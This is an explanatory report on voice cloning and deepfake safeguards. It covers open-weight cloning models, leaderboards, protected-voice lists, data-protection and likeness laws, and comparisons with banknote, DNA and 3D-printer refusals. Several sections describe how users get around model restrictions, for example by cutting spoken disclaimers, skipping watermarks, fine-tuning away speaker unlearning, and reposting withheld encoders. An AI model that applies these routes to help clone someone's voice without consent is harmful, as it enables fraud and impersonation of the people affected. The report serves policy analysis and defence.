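In January 2026, the UK communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X. People had reportedly used its AI tool Grok to make undressed images of others and sexualised images of children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X at first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Later that month it added a built-in restriction, and said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

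In a notice published on 13 October, Ofcom (2026) gave a further update on the investigation and also covered X's handling of hate and terror content. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) separately warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

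A restriction like the one on Grok can protect private individuals as well as celebrities without a list of protected people, because the software only has to detect that a picture shows a real person and that the user wants to undress them. Detecting the person is feasible. OpenAI tested a classifier for GPT-4o on almost 4,000 images. It found 99% of those with a photorealistic person, and about 90% of the images it flagged contained one.

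Voice services can similarly check scripts for sexual content or well-known scams. But much of the harm from a cloned voice comes from ordinary sentences. The same request for bail money may be part of a scam or a radio play, and a service can't tell which from the words alone.

### Are faces easier to protect?

Faces are easier to protect than voices on a service that a company controls. Face recognition is accurate enough to support a much longer list of protected people with fewer false blocks, and a rule against certain pictures can protect people who would never be on a list. A developer can also block famous names, which is useful against casual users who don't bother to find a photograph.

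The advantage is smaller than it appears from the recognition figures, because a company has to cover names, uploaded photographs, and descriptions that produce a likeness without a name or photograph. Cranston's case shows that a well-funded company can have the right policy and still fail to block one of these routes. Better face matching also gives little extra protection when users can run the model themselves.

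## What is left of a restriction when the model's weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on a private computer, change it and pass on copies. The developer can't close a user's account, add a name to a protected list or see what the model generates. Several voice-cloning models with open weights are now available, and the best compete with paid services.

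### What anyone can download

Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS clones a voice from three seconds of speech. The larger version is a file of about 4.5 GB. The programmer Simon Willison notes that people can also try the cloning in a free browser demonstration.

Other developers have made cloning work on cheaper equipment or in more languages. In January 2026 the French laboratory Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which is small enough to run in real time on an ordinary processor. Kyutai says people who run it on their own machines can clone the voice in any recording. VoxCPM2, from April 2026, covers 30 languages, according to OpenBMB's *VoxCPM2* (2026). Zyphra has published a cloning model, ZONOS2, and reports that it reproduces speakers' voices especially well.

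The table compares four models that can clone voices. One of them is the larger version of VibeVoice, which Microsoft released and then withdrew in 2025.

| Model | Languages | Licence | Size or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 10 | Apache 2.0 | File of 2.5 or 4.5 GB |
| Breeze TTS 2 | 2 | Non-commercial | Graphics card with 12 GB of memory |
| Pocket TTS | 6 | CC BY 4.0 | Ordinary processor |
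| VibeVoice 7B | 2 | MIT | About 18 GB of weights |

The Apache, MIT and CC BY licences allow commercial use and let anyone redistribute the model, including altered versions. The Breeze TTS 2 licence allows only research and non-commercial use, and the developer prohibits unauthorised cloning, according to a copy of the model card posted by ngoctham (2026). These terms may give the developer grounds to sue, but they can't make the model refuse to clone a voice.

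### How close they are to paid services

The main independent ranking of speech generators, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, is based on tests in which people hear two models read the same text and choose the more natural one. In mid-2026, it listed 84 models, 15 of them with open weights. The best open model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, scored 1,117. According to the software company Pinggy, Breeze TTS 2 then reached 1,215 in August, ranking sixth out of 100 models and above ElevenLabs' flagship at the time, Eleven v3, which scored 1,177.

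The ranking uses the Elo system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of D points means that listeners prefer the leading model with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a lead of 38 points, a model would be preferred in about 55% of comparisons, so listeners would have heard little difference in quality between the two. ElevenLabs has since released Eleven v4, which leads a separate ranking with 1,341 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. That ranking uses each company's own voices where they exist, so its scores may not be comparable with the earlier ones. The best paid service is probably still ahead, but it isn't clear by how much.

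Likeness to the original voice matters more to an impersonator than naturalness does. When Kyutai launched an earlier model in July 2025, it measured the clones' likeness and their errors in reading 15 English news articles.

| Model | Weights | Similarity to the speaker | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSM | Open | 82.5 | 5.5% |
| Kyutai TTS | Open, but without cloning | 77.1 | 2.8% |
| Chatterbox | Open | 70.3 | 5.5% |
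| Dia | Open | 69.7 | 4.2% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | Closed | 57.4 | 3.1% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | Closed | 48.3 | 4.1% |
| Orpheus | Open | 34.6 | 4.7% |

Four of the five open models produced closer copies than either ElevenLabs model, and the fifth, Orpheus, did worse than both. Kyutai was testing its own product against competitors, and ElevenLabs has released newer models since. Part of the difference may come from recording conditions, because Kyutai's model copies the clip's sound quality as well as the voice. But the best open models do not seem to have been behind on likeness even in 2025.

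An impersonator doesn't need the best model. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, most listeners already accepted clones from a commercial service as the real person, and a telephone line hides many flaws.

### Restrictions the user can leave out

Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that anyone with direct access to a model can leave out an input filter or the steering that TruS applies. GIMP's users could have deleted a banknote detector in the same way.

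vibevoice-community (2025), a group of volunteers who maintain a copy of VibeVoice, include a setting that switches voice cloning off. It may be useful to someone who only wants a generic voice, but the user decides whether to turn it on.

Safeguards on the finished speech have a similar weakness. VibeVoice's model card for the 7B version lists an audible statement that AI generated the speech, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests that would help detect patterns of abuse. An impersonator can cut the spoken disclaimer out of a recording. The log can only cover requests that reach the developer, and someone running a private copy doesn't need to send any.

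The watermark could last longer, depending on how the developer adds it. If separate code marks the speech after the model has generated it, the user can skip that step. A developer could instead train the model so that its weights produce marked speech, although fine-tuning might weaken the mark. There appears to be no public test of whether the copies of VibeVoice now in circulation still watermark their speech. Even if they do, the mark would only help investigators trace a clone.

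### Restrictions in the weights

Speaker unlearning should do better, because the restriction is part of the file people download. But users can change the weights too, and fine-tuning is now a standard feature. The volunteers who maintain VibeVoice added it and advertise it as a way to adapt the model to a new language or voice. OpenBMB has supported it since December 2025.

The only evidence on whether a removed voice can return to a voice generator comes from VoiceBox, where Kim, Kang and colleagues unintentionally brought back one removed voice while training the model to remove a second. Ordinary fine-tuning might also bring back a protected voice, even if the user had no interest in that person.

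The proposed solution, CORTIS, sets limits on how the weights may change, which a developer can follow when updating its own model. It would not stop a user who downloads the model from fine-tuning it without those limits.

No published experiment on speaker unlearning appears to have measured how much effort a deliberate reversal would take. Lertpetchpun and colleagues list it as future work. The wider evidence comes from other kinds of model:

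- In image generators, researchers have often recovered erased faces, mostly by searching for inputs that still produced them.
- In language models, a small amount of fine-tuning has repeatedly restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, sometimes even when the new training text had nothing to do with the subject.
- Some researchers have trained language models to resist reversal by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training and penalising the model when they succeed. These models tend to resist attacks like the simulated ones but fail against others.

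These results don't prove that a removed voice would come back as easily. A voice generator might need more careful fine-tuning to keep its speech clear. But a voice may be easier to restore than a body of knowledge, because the user can supply the missing information in a reference clip, and the model only has to handle that clip like any other.

Users may not need to reverse a removal, because old versions stay available. Suppose a developer removes 50 people's voices from a model in March and another 50 in September. Anyone who downloaded the March version can still use it to clone the voices of the second group, and has no reason to update unless the new version is better in some other way. Old colour copiers can still block copies of new banknotes, because the new notes carry the same circles as the old ones.

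### Why filtering the training data does little

The most durable way to withhold knowledge from a language model seems to be leaving it out of the training data. Fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge the model never acquired, so anyone who wants to add it has to train the model on new material. This could keep details of a dangerous technique out of an otherwise useful model.

Leaving a voice out of the training data doesn't protect it, because a zero-shot model learns to copy voices in general and gets the particular voice from the user. This is why leaving ten readers out of VoiceBox's training data made so little difference. Similarly, a language model that knows nothing about a subject can often use information that the user puts in the prompt. In voice cloning, every prompt includes that information because it contains the reference clip.

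To prevent cloning by filtering the training data, a developer would have to leave out most speakers, not just the protected ones, so that the model never learned how voices vary. The resulting generator would have a few fixed voices and could still be a good product, but it would no longer clone anybody.

### Leaving out the part that reads a new voice

Some developers have reached a similar result by training a cloning model and publishing only part of it. Many voice generators have an encoder, a network that converts a recording into numbers the rest of the model uses. The developer can keep the encoder private and publish its output for a set of approved voices. Users can then generate speech from any text in those voices but can't directly add a new one.

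Refusing all cloning protects everyone and needs no list of protected voices. It also makes no recognition errors, because the software doesn't have to identify the speaker. But it also refuses people who want to copy their own voices.

At least three developers have tried it:

- ByteDance released MegaTTS3 in 2025 without its encoder "for security issues", according to the company's model card. Researchers could submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and ByteDance would publish the numbers for those that passed a safety check.
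- Kyutai (2025) withheld the equivalent part of Kyutai TTS "to prevent abuse". It supplied hundreds of voices from public collections and invited people to donate their own.
- Mistral, a French AI company, released Voxtral TTS in March 2026 with 20 preset voices. If a user supplies a reference clip, the program stops with an error message because the public weights don't include the encoder, as vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* explains.

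The restriction on MegaTTS3 did not last. By about July 2025, the Hugging Face user drbaph had posted *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, a complete version with an encoder. The encoder's origin is unclear. The description offers a one-click Windows installer and says the model can clone a voice from 3 to 24 seconds of audio.

According to daily.dev, an outside developer has reported approximate cloning with Voxtral without the missing part, which weakens that model's restriction too. This workaround is probably too much trouble for a casual impersonator, who could use Qwen3-TTS instead.

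Mistral also has a commercial reason to keep the encoder private. Customers of its paid service can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, according to Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). In the company's tests, native speakers of nine languages preferred those clones to ones from ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of cases. The free version sounds natural enough to advertise the paid service, but without the encoder it doesn't replace that service for customers who want to clone voices.

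Six months after withholding voice cloning from Kyutai TTS, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which clones voices on the user's computer. Kyutai let anyone download a version without cloning, but put the cloning weights behind an access gate whose terms require the speaker's consent. A project called OpenEnsemble then posted the English cloning weights without the gate, as the CC BY licence allowed. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* repeats Kyutai's ban on cloning without consent, but nothing in the download process checks for consent.

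### What happened when Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice

Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 as a research tool for generating long conversations, such as podcasts, with up to four speakers. The larger version followed a day later. By 4 September the company had taken the project offline. On 5 September it said that people had used VibeVoice "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). It did not describe the misuse or say how much there had been.

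Volunteers made a backup on 4 September, the day before the explanation appeared. Microsoft had released the code and models under the MIT licence, which allowed the volunteers to copy and change them. They later added fine-tuning, so the public version of VibeVoice became more capable after Microsoft withdrew it. In August 2026 the larger model was still available to download in a format that works with widely used AI software. Microsoft's page for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was also still online, although the company had removed the code for running it.

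The withdrawal may still have had some effect, since it ended official support, made the model slightly harder to find, and probably discouraged companies that wanted to use it in a product. But these are mostly obstacles for lawful users, and an impersonator who already had a copy could keep using it.

Microsoft was more careful with its next model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025. It generates speech fast enough for live conversation, which would make it particularly useful for fraudulent phone calls. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, Microsoft (2025) supplied the voices already encoded and asked anyone who needed a different one to contact the company. The volunteers who restored the original VibeVoice confirmed that the new model could not clone voices, because Microsoft had removed the component needed for cloning before release.

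Timing seems to explain much of the difference between the two releases. Microsoft could leave a component out of VibeVoice-Realtime before anyone had a copy, but people already had the original model, so Microsoft could only ask them to stop using it.

### Should developers publish cloning models?

Some people with the best reasons to clone a voice, such as patients who have already lost their speech, can't pass a live consent check. With an open model they can make the clone themselves from old home videos, without having to persuade a company's staff or send the company private recordings. They can also keep the voice if the company closes or raises its prices. Lee and colleagues argue that banning voice generation altogether would undermine technology critical for accessibility.

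Open models also help speakers of languages that companies neglect because the market is too small. Voxtral TTS covers nine languages, all widely spoken, but with open weights, a university or a group of volunteers can fine-tune a model on another language. Open models can also cost much less to use. The cheapest one in the Artificial Analysis ranking costs $0.65 per million characters through a hosted service, compared with about $100 for Eleven v3.

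Researchers, including those who work on protection, also need open models. The experiments with speaker unlearning on StyleTTS2 and with steering on F5-TTS would have been impossible with a model that ElevenLabs kept on its own servers.

In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a Hugging Face user named twpc made the related argument that outside developers could find vulnerabilities and make the system more secure if ByteDance released the missing encoder. This is a good argument for publishing software with accidental flaws, which its developers can fix once someone reports them. It works less well for voice cloning, where the danger comes from the model doing what its developers intended.

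The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. A company that finds a serious problem in its hosted service can add a filter or switch off cloning the same day, but VibeVoice remained available a year after Microsoft tried to withdraw it. The developer also has to decide before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

When several open models already exist, releasing one more probably makes little difference in most cases. But every developer can use that argument, and together their releases have made cloning cheaper, faster and available in more languages. A new model can also give fraudsters a useful new capability even if its voice quality is ordinary. Pocket TTS, for instance, made cloning possible on a computer without a graphics card.

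Much of the benefit doesn't depend on cloning. An audiobook, a screen reader or a telephone assistant needs a pleasant voice but rarely a particular person's. The public version of Voxtral had about 87,000 downloads in one month, according to Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, even though users can't directly add voices to it. A developer could therefore satisfy many users by publishing fixed voices and offering cloning through a service with proper consent checks. Patients who can't pass those checks and researchers who study cloning would need separate arrangements.

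The case for withholding the encoder was stronger when few alternatives existed. A developer that withholds it today still avoids contributing to the problem and makes its own model less convenient for impersonation. But withholding it can't do much to protect any particular person while Qwen3-TTS and similar models remain available.

### How much abuse involves open models?

Nobody knows what share of voice-cloning abuse involves open models. The FBI's complaint figures don't separate voice cloning from other uses of AI or identify the software used. Microsoft mentioned misuse of VibeVoice without giving a number.

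The best-known case with an identified tool, the fake Biden call, involved ElevenLabs, a hosted service. Impersonators may prefer hosted services because they are easier to use, or these services may just be easier to identify, since they keep account and payment records and may run their own detectors. Someone who clones a voice on a private computer leaves no such records with a company.

Download counts don't help much either. Hugging Face listed 1,913 downloads in a month for ByteDance's incomplete MegaTTS3 and three for a copy of the complete version. But a single download can produce any number of clones, and people can get the same files elsewhere. The counts also leave out people who use an open model through someone else's website.

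Websites that run open models weaken the distinction between a casual impersonator who uses a hosted service and a skilled one who runs a private model. A person with no technical knowledge can already try Qwen3-TTS in a browser, and anyone with a suitable computer could offer a similar site without a filter or consent check. Even if every major company adopted the same list of protected voices, many of the users they refused could still clone those voices on such sites.

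## Who would be protected, and who could make every developer comply?

If voice-cloning companies shared a list of protected voices, users refused by one company would find it harder to switch to another. Governments would probably have to make companies adopt the list, since five of the six services in the 2024 test blocked nobody.

### Whose voices would go on the list?

Heads of state and government are the easiest group to protect, because there are only a few hundred of them and their offices can supply good recordings. They also need protection, since a false announcement in one of their voices could do harm within minutes. But they are also the people satirists and journalists have the most reason to imitate. The group would be hard to keep small, because a fake call the night before a vote could hurt a candidate for mayor as much as a president. A list of every candidate in every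 election would be very long and always changing.

Performers have a different claim, because a clone can compete with them for work. More than 16,000 people signed an open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in support of a US bill on voice and likeness, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). A filter that checked each clip against 16,000 protected voices would have to make no more than about one false match in 1.6 million comparisons to refuse no more than 1% of innocent clips. No voice filter has been shown to do this without missing many protected voices.

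Most victims of scam calls are neither politicians nor performers. Save Our Voices Now (2026), a British campaign, wants the law to give everyone ownership of their own voice. A filter that listed everyone in Britain would be useless, because almost any clip would match somebody. The campaign's second demand, that AI developers be made to prove the speaker consented, is more practical, because a service could do this with a live consent check.

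A list would then be an extra safeguard for people whom impersonators often target, in case someone got past the consent check.

### Joining, leaving and appealing

Applicants would have to prove their identity and show that the recording was of their own voice. If the operator checked only identity, a voice actor could submit a rival's recordings and make every service refuse to clone the rival's voice. The operator could ask applicants to show an identity document and read a random sentence on a video call. A union could vouch for its members, and a government office could vouch for its ministers.

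No country appears to have written rules for a list like this. The closest is the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would let people decide who may use realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. It covers many of the same practical questions but would not create a protected list.

Under the bill, a living adult could license their voice only in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and for no more than ten years. A child's licence could last no more than five years and would need a court's approval. A protected list could record permissions in a similar way, so that a studio with an actor's licence could clone the actor's voice while other users could not.

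The bill would also let heirs control a dead person's voice for ten years, then renew the right for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if the voice was still in authorised public use. Having a recording on sale would count as use, so the heirs of a successful singer could probably keep renewing. A list that followed these rules would grow for decades. The US Copyright Office would keep a public directory of the renewed rights, but developers couldn't use it as a filter because it would contain names and contact details rather than voice recordings.

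People might also want to leave the list, and politicians might lose their place on it when they left office. The operator of a filter could delete an entry immediately, but a developer that had used speaker unlearning might have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

The bill's appeals process covers only clips that a platform has already removed. The person who posted the clip could object by sending a statement under penalty of perjury, signed in person before a notary. The platform could restore the clip, but only after at least 14 days. Earlier drafts gave users no formal way to object, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. This procedure would be far too slow for someone refused a clone of their own voice, since a live reading could settle most of those cases in minutes. A person would have to judge a claim of parody, and a joke about the news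 may not be worth publishing two weeks later.

### The risk of storing voiceprints

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a speaker embedding is biometric data if an organisation uses it to identify someone. The GDPR forbids that use unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. People who ask to join a protected list can give consent, but a filter also has to compute an embedding for everyone else whose voice a user uploads.

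EU data protection authorities consider a similar case in their guidance on video cameras, in which a hotel uses face recognition to greet important guests who have all agreed to it. The authorities concluded that the hotel would also need consent from every other guest whose face it scanned. A voice filter would probably need consent from everyone whose voice it checked, unless a law gave companies another legal basis for the check. In the United States, Illinois requires companies to get a written release before they collect a voiceprint.

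These rules protect people only if regulators and courts enforce them. Equity, the British performers' union, says in a petition that enforcement of copyright law and the GDPR is "completely lacking" (Megaphone UK, *Protect Performers*).

A leak of the protected list would be serious because people can't change their voices the way they can change a stolen password. Some generators accept an encoded voice in place of a recording, as MegaTTS3 does with the voices ByteDance has approved. If the list stored voices in a form that a generator could use, a thief could clone everyone on it. Embeddings from a separate recognition network would be less useful for cloning, but could still help someone identify a protected person in an anonymous recording.

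A central operator could keep the list of embeddings secret and check clips for every service, but it would receive data about every cloning request, including those from patients and journalists. Sending the list to each developer instead would create many more copies that could leak. Anyone with a copy of the list and the recognition network could also test altered clips in private until one passed the check.

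### Parody, journalism and similar voices

Whether a clone is lawful depends mostly on how someone uses it, but a generator has to produce or refuse it before that use occurs. The US Senate's bill exempts replicas in news reports, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless they are sexually explicit. A documentary would lose its exemption if it gave the false impression that a recording was authentic. The same ten seconds of a president's cloned voice might therefore be lawful in a comedy programme but unlawful in a social media post that presents it as real.

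A generator receives only the clip and the text, so it can't reliably make this distinction. Refusing every clone of a protected voice would block lawful satire, but allowing clones whenever the user claims parody would let impersonators make them by lying. The operator could approve some news organisations and comedians in advance, much as central banks supply images of money to people with a legitimate use. That would favour established broadcasters over amateurs making comedy at home.

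People who naturally sound like a celebrity would have a similar problem. The bill covers copies that are "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice. It exempts a purely coincidental resemblance, but only if the person being resembled is not publicly known or their voice has no commercial value, so someone who sounds like a film star could not rely on the exemption when publishing a clone of their own voice. They could still argue in court that the voice was theirs and that listeners would not take it for the star's, but with a compulsory list, the software might refuse to clone their voice before they had a chance to make that case.

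### What the law provides in December 2026

The table separates the duties of people who publish clones, platforms that host them, and companies that make the tools.

| Measure | Status | Publishers | Platforms | Toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuda ruling, Japan | District court decision | Must not exploit a performer's voice without permission | No general duty reported | No duty reported |
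| EU AI Act | Law | Must disclose deepfakes | No voice removal procedure | Must mark synthetic audio |
| Danish likeness bill | Final status unclear | May owe compensation | May have to remove clones | No duty reported |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | In force since 2024 | Need permission | No separate removal procedure | Liable for some tools |
| NO FAKES Act, US | Bill, blocked in the Senate | Would need permission | Would have to remove clones after notice | Would be liable for some tools |

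The Japanese case concerned Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for his deep voice in the animated series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account had used an AI voice similar to his to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends. The defence argued that the voice only sounded like Tsuda's. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court held that using a voice with the obvious intention of exploiting its commercial appeal infringes the performer's publicity rights (Yamaguchi, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, Associated Press). It was the first Japanese ruling to recognise a right to one's voice.

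The court dismissed Tsuda's request to delete the videos because the account had already closed. The ruling also depends on the voice's commercial appeal, so it may not help a private person whose voice has no market value. The case concerned the videos, and the reported decision imposes no duty on the company that made the voice generator. Higher courts could disagree with the ruling.

Some public figures in Europe have turned to trademark law. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, has applied to register a four-second recording of herself saying "Io sono Giorgia Meloni" ("I am Giorgia Meloni"). The application was still pending in October, when *Italy's Meloni follows pop stars in seeking to trademark her voice* (Zampano) cited Italian media reports that a trademark would not automatically prevent imitations. A trademark protects a particular sign used in trade, so a clone of Meloni's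 voice reading a different sentence might not infringe it.

The EU AI Act requires companies to mark the synthetic audio their systems generate so that software can detect it. Organisations and professionals who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for satire and art. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for both duties, but the European Commission later proposed giving companies more time to add the marks to audio from existing generators. Neither duty stops a generator from copying a voice. The disclosure rule doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and a fraudster would ignore it.

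Denmark has gone further with a bill that would let people demand the removal of unauthorised AI copies of their face, body or voice and seek compensation. The bill's status is hard to confirm. In June, Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) listed Denmark among the countries with personality rights in statute, but in late August, Ben-David's *Matt Lucas among stars calling for law to protect against AI* (2026) described the country as still moving to strengthen its protections.

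Britain has no separate right to one's voice. Copyright protects recordings rather than a person's voice, so it often doesn't cover a convincing imitation, according to Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas*. Famous artists can sometimes sue a business for falsely suggesting that they endorse it, but this is little use to anyone else. A government report in March 2026 raised the option of a new "personality right", according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

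The Save Our Voices Now campaign increased the pressure in August, with support from actors including Hugh Bonneville and Nicola Coughlan. The government replied that it would consult on digital replicas, Figueiredo (2026) reported on 1 September in *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*. In November, Equity secured AI protections for film and television performers through a collective agreement, according to Creamer (2026) in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*. Such an agreement binds the production companies it covers, but not other people who use cloning apps.

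On 30 November, Equity published an open letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for personality rights that would also cover politicians and the public. The union said more than 5,000 members had signed, including Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a reply, and Britain has not yet created these rights.

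The US Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its main supporters, tried to get it through the full Senate on 30 September, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It does not appear to have passed since.

The bill would require platforms to remove an unauthorised clone after a valid notice. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies of the same file, which software can identify by its digital fingerprint. A recording of the same cloned voice reading a new sentence would not match that fingerprint, and under the bill platforms would have no general duty to look for replicas.

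Even if the bill passed, it might not cover a typical family emergency scam, because it mainly concerns clones made available to the public. A scam call to a grandparent is private, so it would probably fall under fraud law instead.

### When is a toolmaker liable?

The NO FAKES Act would make a company liable for a tool "primarily designed" to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation. It would also cover a tool that has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from making such replicas, or that the company promotes for that purpose. The company would be liable only if it knew what the tool was or deliberately avoided knowing. In most cases, a liable company would owe at least $25,000 per product, and a liable individual would owe at least $5,000.

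An app sold as a generator of Taylor Swift's voice would probably meet this description. A model fine-tuned on one singer's recordings and shared without permission might meet it too, since its main use is to produce that singer's voice.

A general zero-shot model is different because its developers didn't design it to copy anyone in particular, it has many lawful uses, and the user chooses whose voice to clone by supplying a clip. The bill would also explicitly protect toolmakers from being held liable just because other people used their tools to publish unauthorised replicas, unless the tools meet one of the three descriptions. A company could therefore let customers clone President Biden's voice, as Speechify did in tests, and probably avoid liability as a toolmaker if it didn't advertise the service for that purpose.

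Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which inspired parts of the federal bill, has a similar rule for tools whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. A claimant might argue that producing people's voices is what a cloning service does. The company would reply that most of its customers have permission, and it would probably have the better argument if it had taken reasonable steps to verify this. The NO FAKES Act would leave existing state laws on such tools in place.

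China's rules put a more direct duty on toolmakers. Since 2023, companies that offer voice or face editing have had to prompt users to inform the person whose voice or face is being edited and get their separate consent. But a company can comply by showing a reminder, and the rule does not require the software to recognise anyone.

None of these measures requires a generator to refuse to clone the voices of named people, and no law appears to. The nearest equivalent would be a court order in an individual case. The NO FAKES Act would let a successful claimant ask for an injunction, and a judge might order a company to stop its service from producing that person's voice. The claimant would first have to show that the company was liable, which would be difficult for a general tool.

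### Why central banks had an easier task

A few central banks dealt with a few manufacturers and gave them one closed component for free. By contrast, everyone with a voice might want protection, anyone with a suitable computer can run a cloning service, and it isn't clear who would pay to maintain a shared voice filter.

The law on banknotes is also much clearer. Counterfeiting is a crime almost everywhere, and very few people have a good reason to print a realistic copy of a banknote. Cloning a voice is usually lawful if the speaker agrees, so software would have to check for consent as well as recognise the voice. Although banknotes are the easier case, the European proposal of 2003 to make detection compulsory does not appear to have become law.

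Heads of government are the closest match to central banks. A few dozen governments could form a similar group, supply recordings of their leaders, and give hosted services a free filter. The list would be short, and nobody would have to prove that a prime minister's voice needs protecting. But satirists would have good reason to distrust a system that let politicians decide who could imitate them.

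### Should a shared list be compulsory?

None of the main groups in the debate seems to have called for a compulsory shared list. OpenAI proposed a no-go list in 2024, but as one of several safeguards for releasing voice cloning widely. Performers' unions and campaigners mostly want legal rights over voices and penalties for people who violate those rights.

Some of their arguments would also support a list. Senator Chris Coons, who sponsored the NO FAKES Act, says that every American should be able to decide how others use their voice. That is hard to do through lawsuits alone, because a claimant has to discover the clone and then find the person who made it. A refusal works before the harm occurs. If the law applied to every hosted service, a company that refused to clone a protected voice would also lose fewer customers to competitors.

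Opponents of the NO FAKES Act already think it would restrict too much speech. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Tell Congress*, argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. NetChoice, a technology industry group, says it would give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful content. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, also worries that it could chill free speech. But YouTube and TikTok support the bill, so the industry is divided.

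These objections concern clips already published, and they would apply more strongly to a list of protected voices. When a platform removes a parody, its author can still show a court what it contained, but if a generator refuses to make the parody, there may be nothing to show. A government could also add its own officials to a compulsory list to prevent mockery, and users might never learn who was on it.

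A law requiring hosted services to check the speaker's consent would avoid much of this, and wouldn't need a central store of voiceprints. It would still need exceptions for patients who can't pass a live check and for satirists, since politicians rarely consent to satire of themselves. A short compulsory list could add some protection for national leaders and election candidates, if it had public criteria, expiry dates and an independent body to hear appeals.

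Either law would be difficult to enforce abroad. Save Our Voices Now calls for British courts to be able to act against any platform that serves British users, wherever it is based. This could work against a company with customers and bank accounts in Britain. But the anonymous owner of a website that runs a downloaded model could ignore the court and, if the authorities blocked the site, open another under a new name.

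## What do other tools with built-in refusals show about limiting misuse of AI?

Comparing only banknotes and voices can't show which of their many differences matter. DNA suppliers, 3D printer makers and photo-hosting websites have also tried, or been pressed, to refuse one harmful use of a general service.

### DNA suppliers that check their orders

Researchers can order synthetic DNA online. Many suppliers first use software to compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence, and can refuse the order.

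Synthetic DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily, but governments are now starting to require it (Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that will require everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security non-profit NTI. Suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that NIST has tested, and report suspicious orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and buyers who break it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

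The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised, much as a colour copier refuses to copy a banknote. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many older machines already in use, which the policy doesn't cover.

Privately funded buyers are also exempt. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. Major US suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market, and Congress is considering two bills. Hopkins suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Voice-cloning companies face similar competition from laxer services, but their customers have many more suppliers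 to choose from.

Screening works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one already on the list. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* warns that screening becomes less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence but keeps its harmful function. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some screening programs missed redesigned versions of harmful proteins in computer tests. After software updates, the programs caught most of them, though not all.

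Google DeepMind has tried an equivalent of the EURion constellation for proteins. Its SynthID Bio, a proof of concept described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, watermarks AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A supplier could check for the mark, but would find it only if the design tool had added it.

Nobody can say how many attacks screening has prevented, because attempts are very rare and a refused customer may never have intended harm. The available evidence covers how many suppliers screen and how well they do in tests. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want bad actors to be unsure which suppliers would let an order through. Central banks keep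 their detector secret for a similar reason.

### Printers that would refuse to make guns

Some people use 3D printers to make guns without serial numbers, which police find hard to trace. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, proposed that printers block gun parts with a system modelled on banknote detection. It doubted that marks in the design files would work, so printers would have to recognise the parts by their shape.

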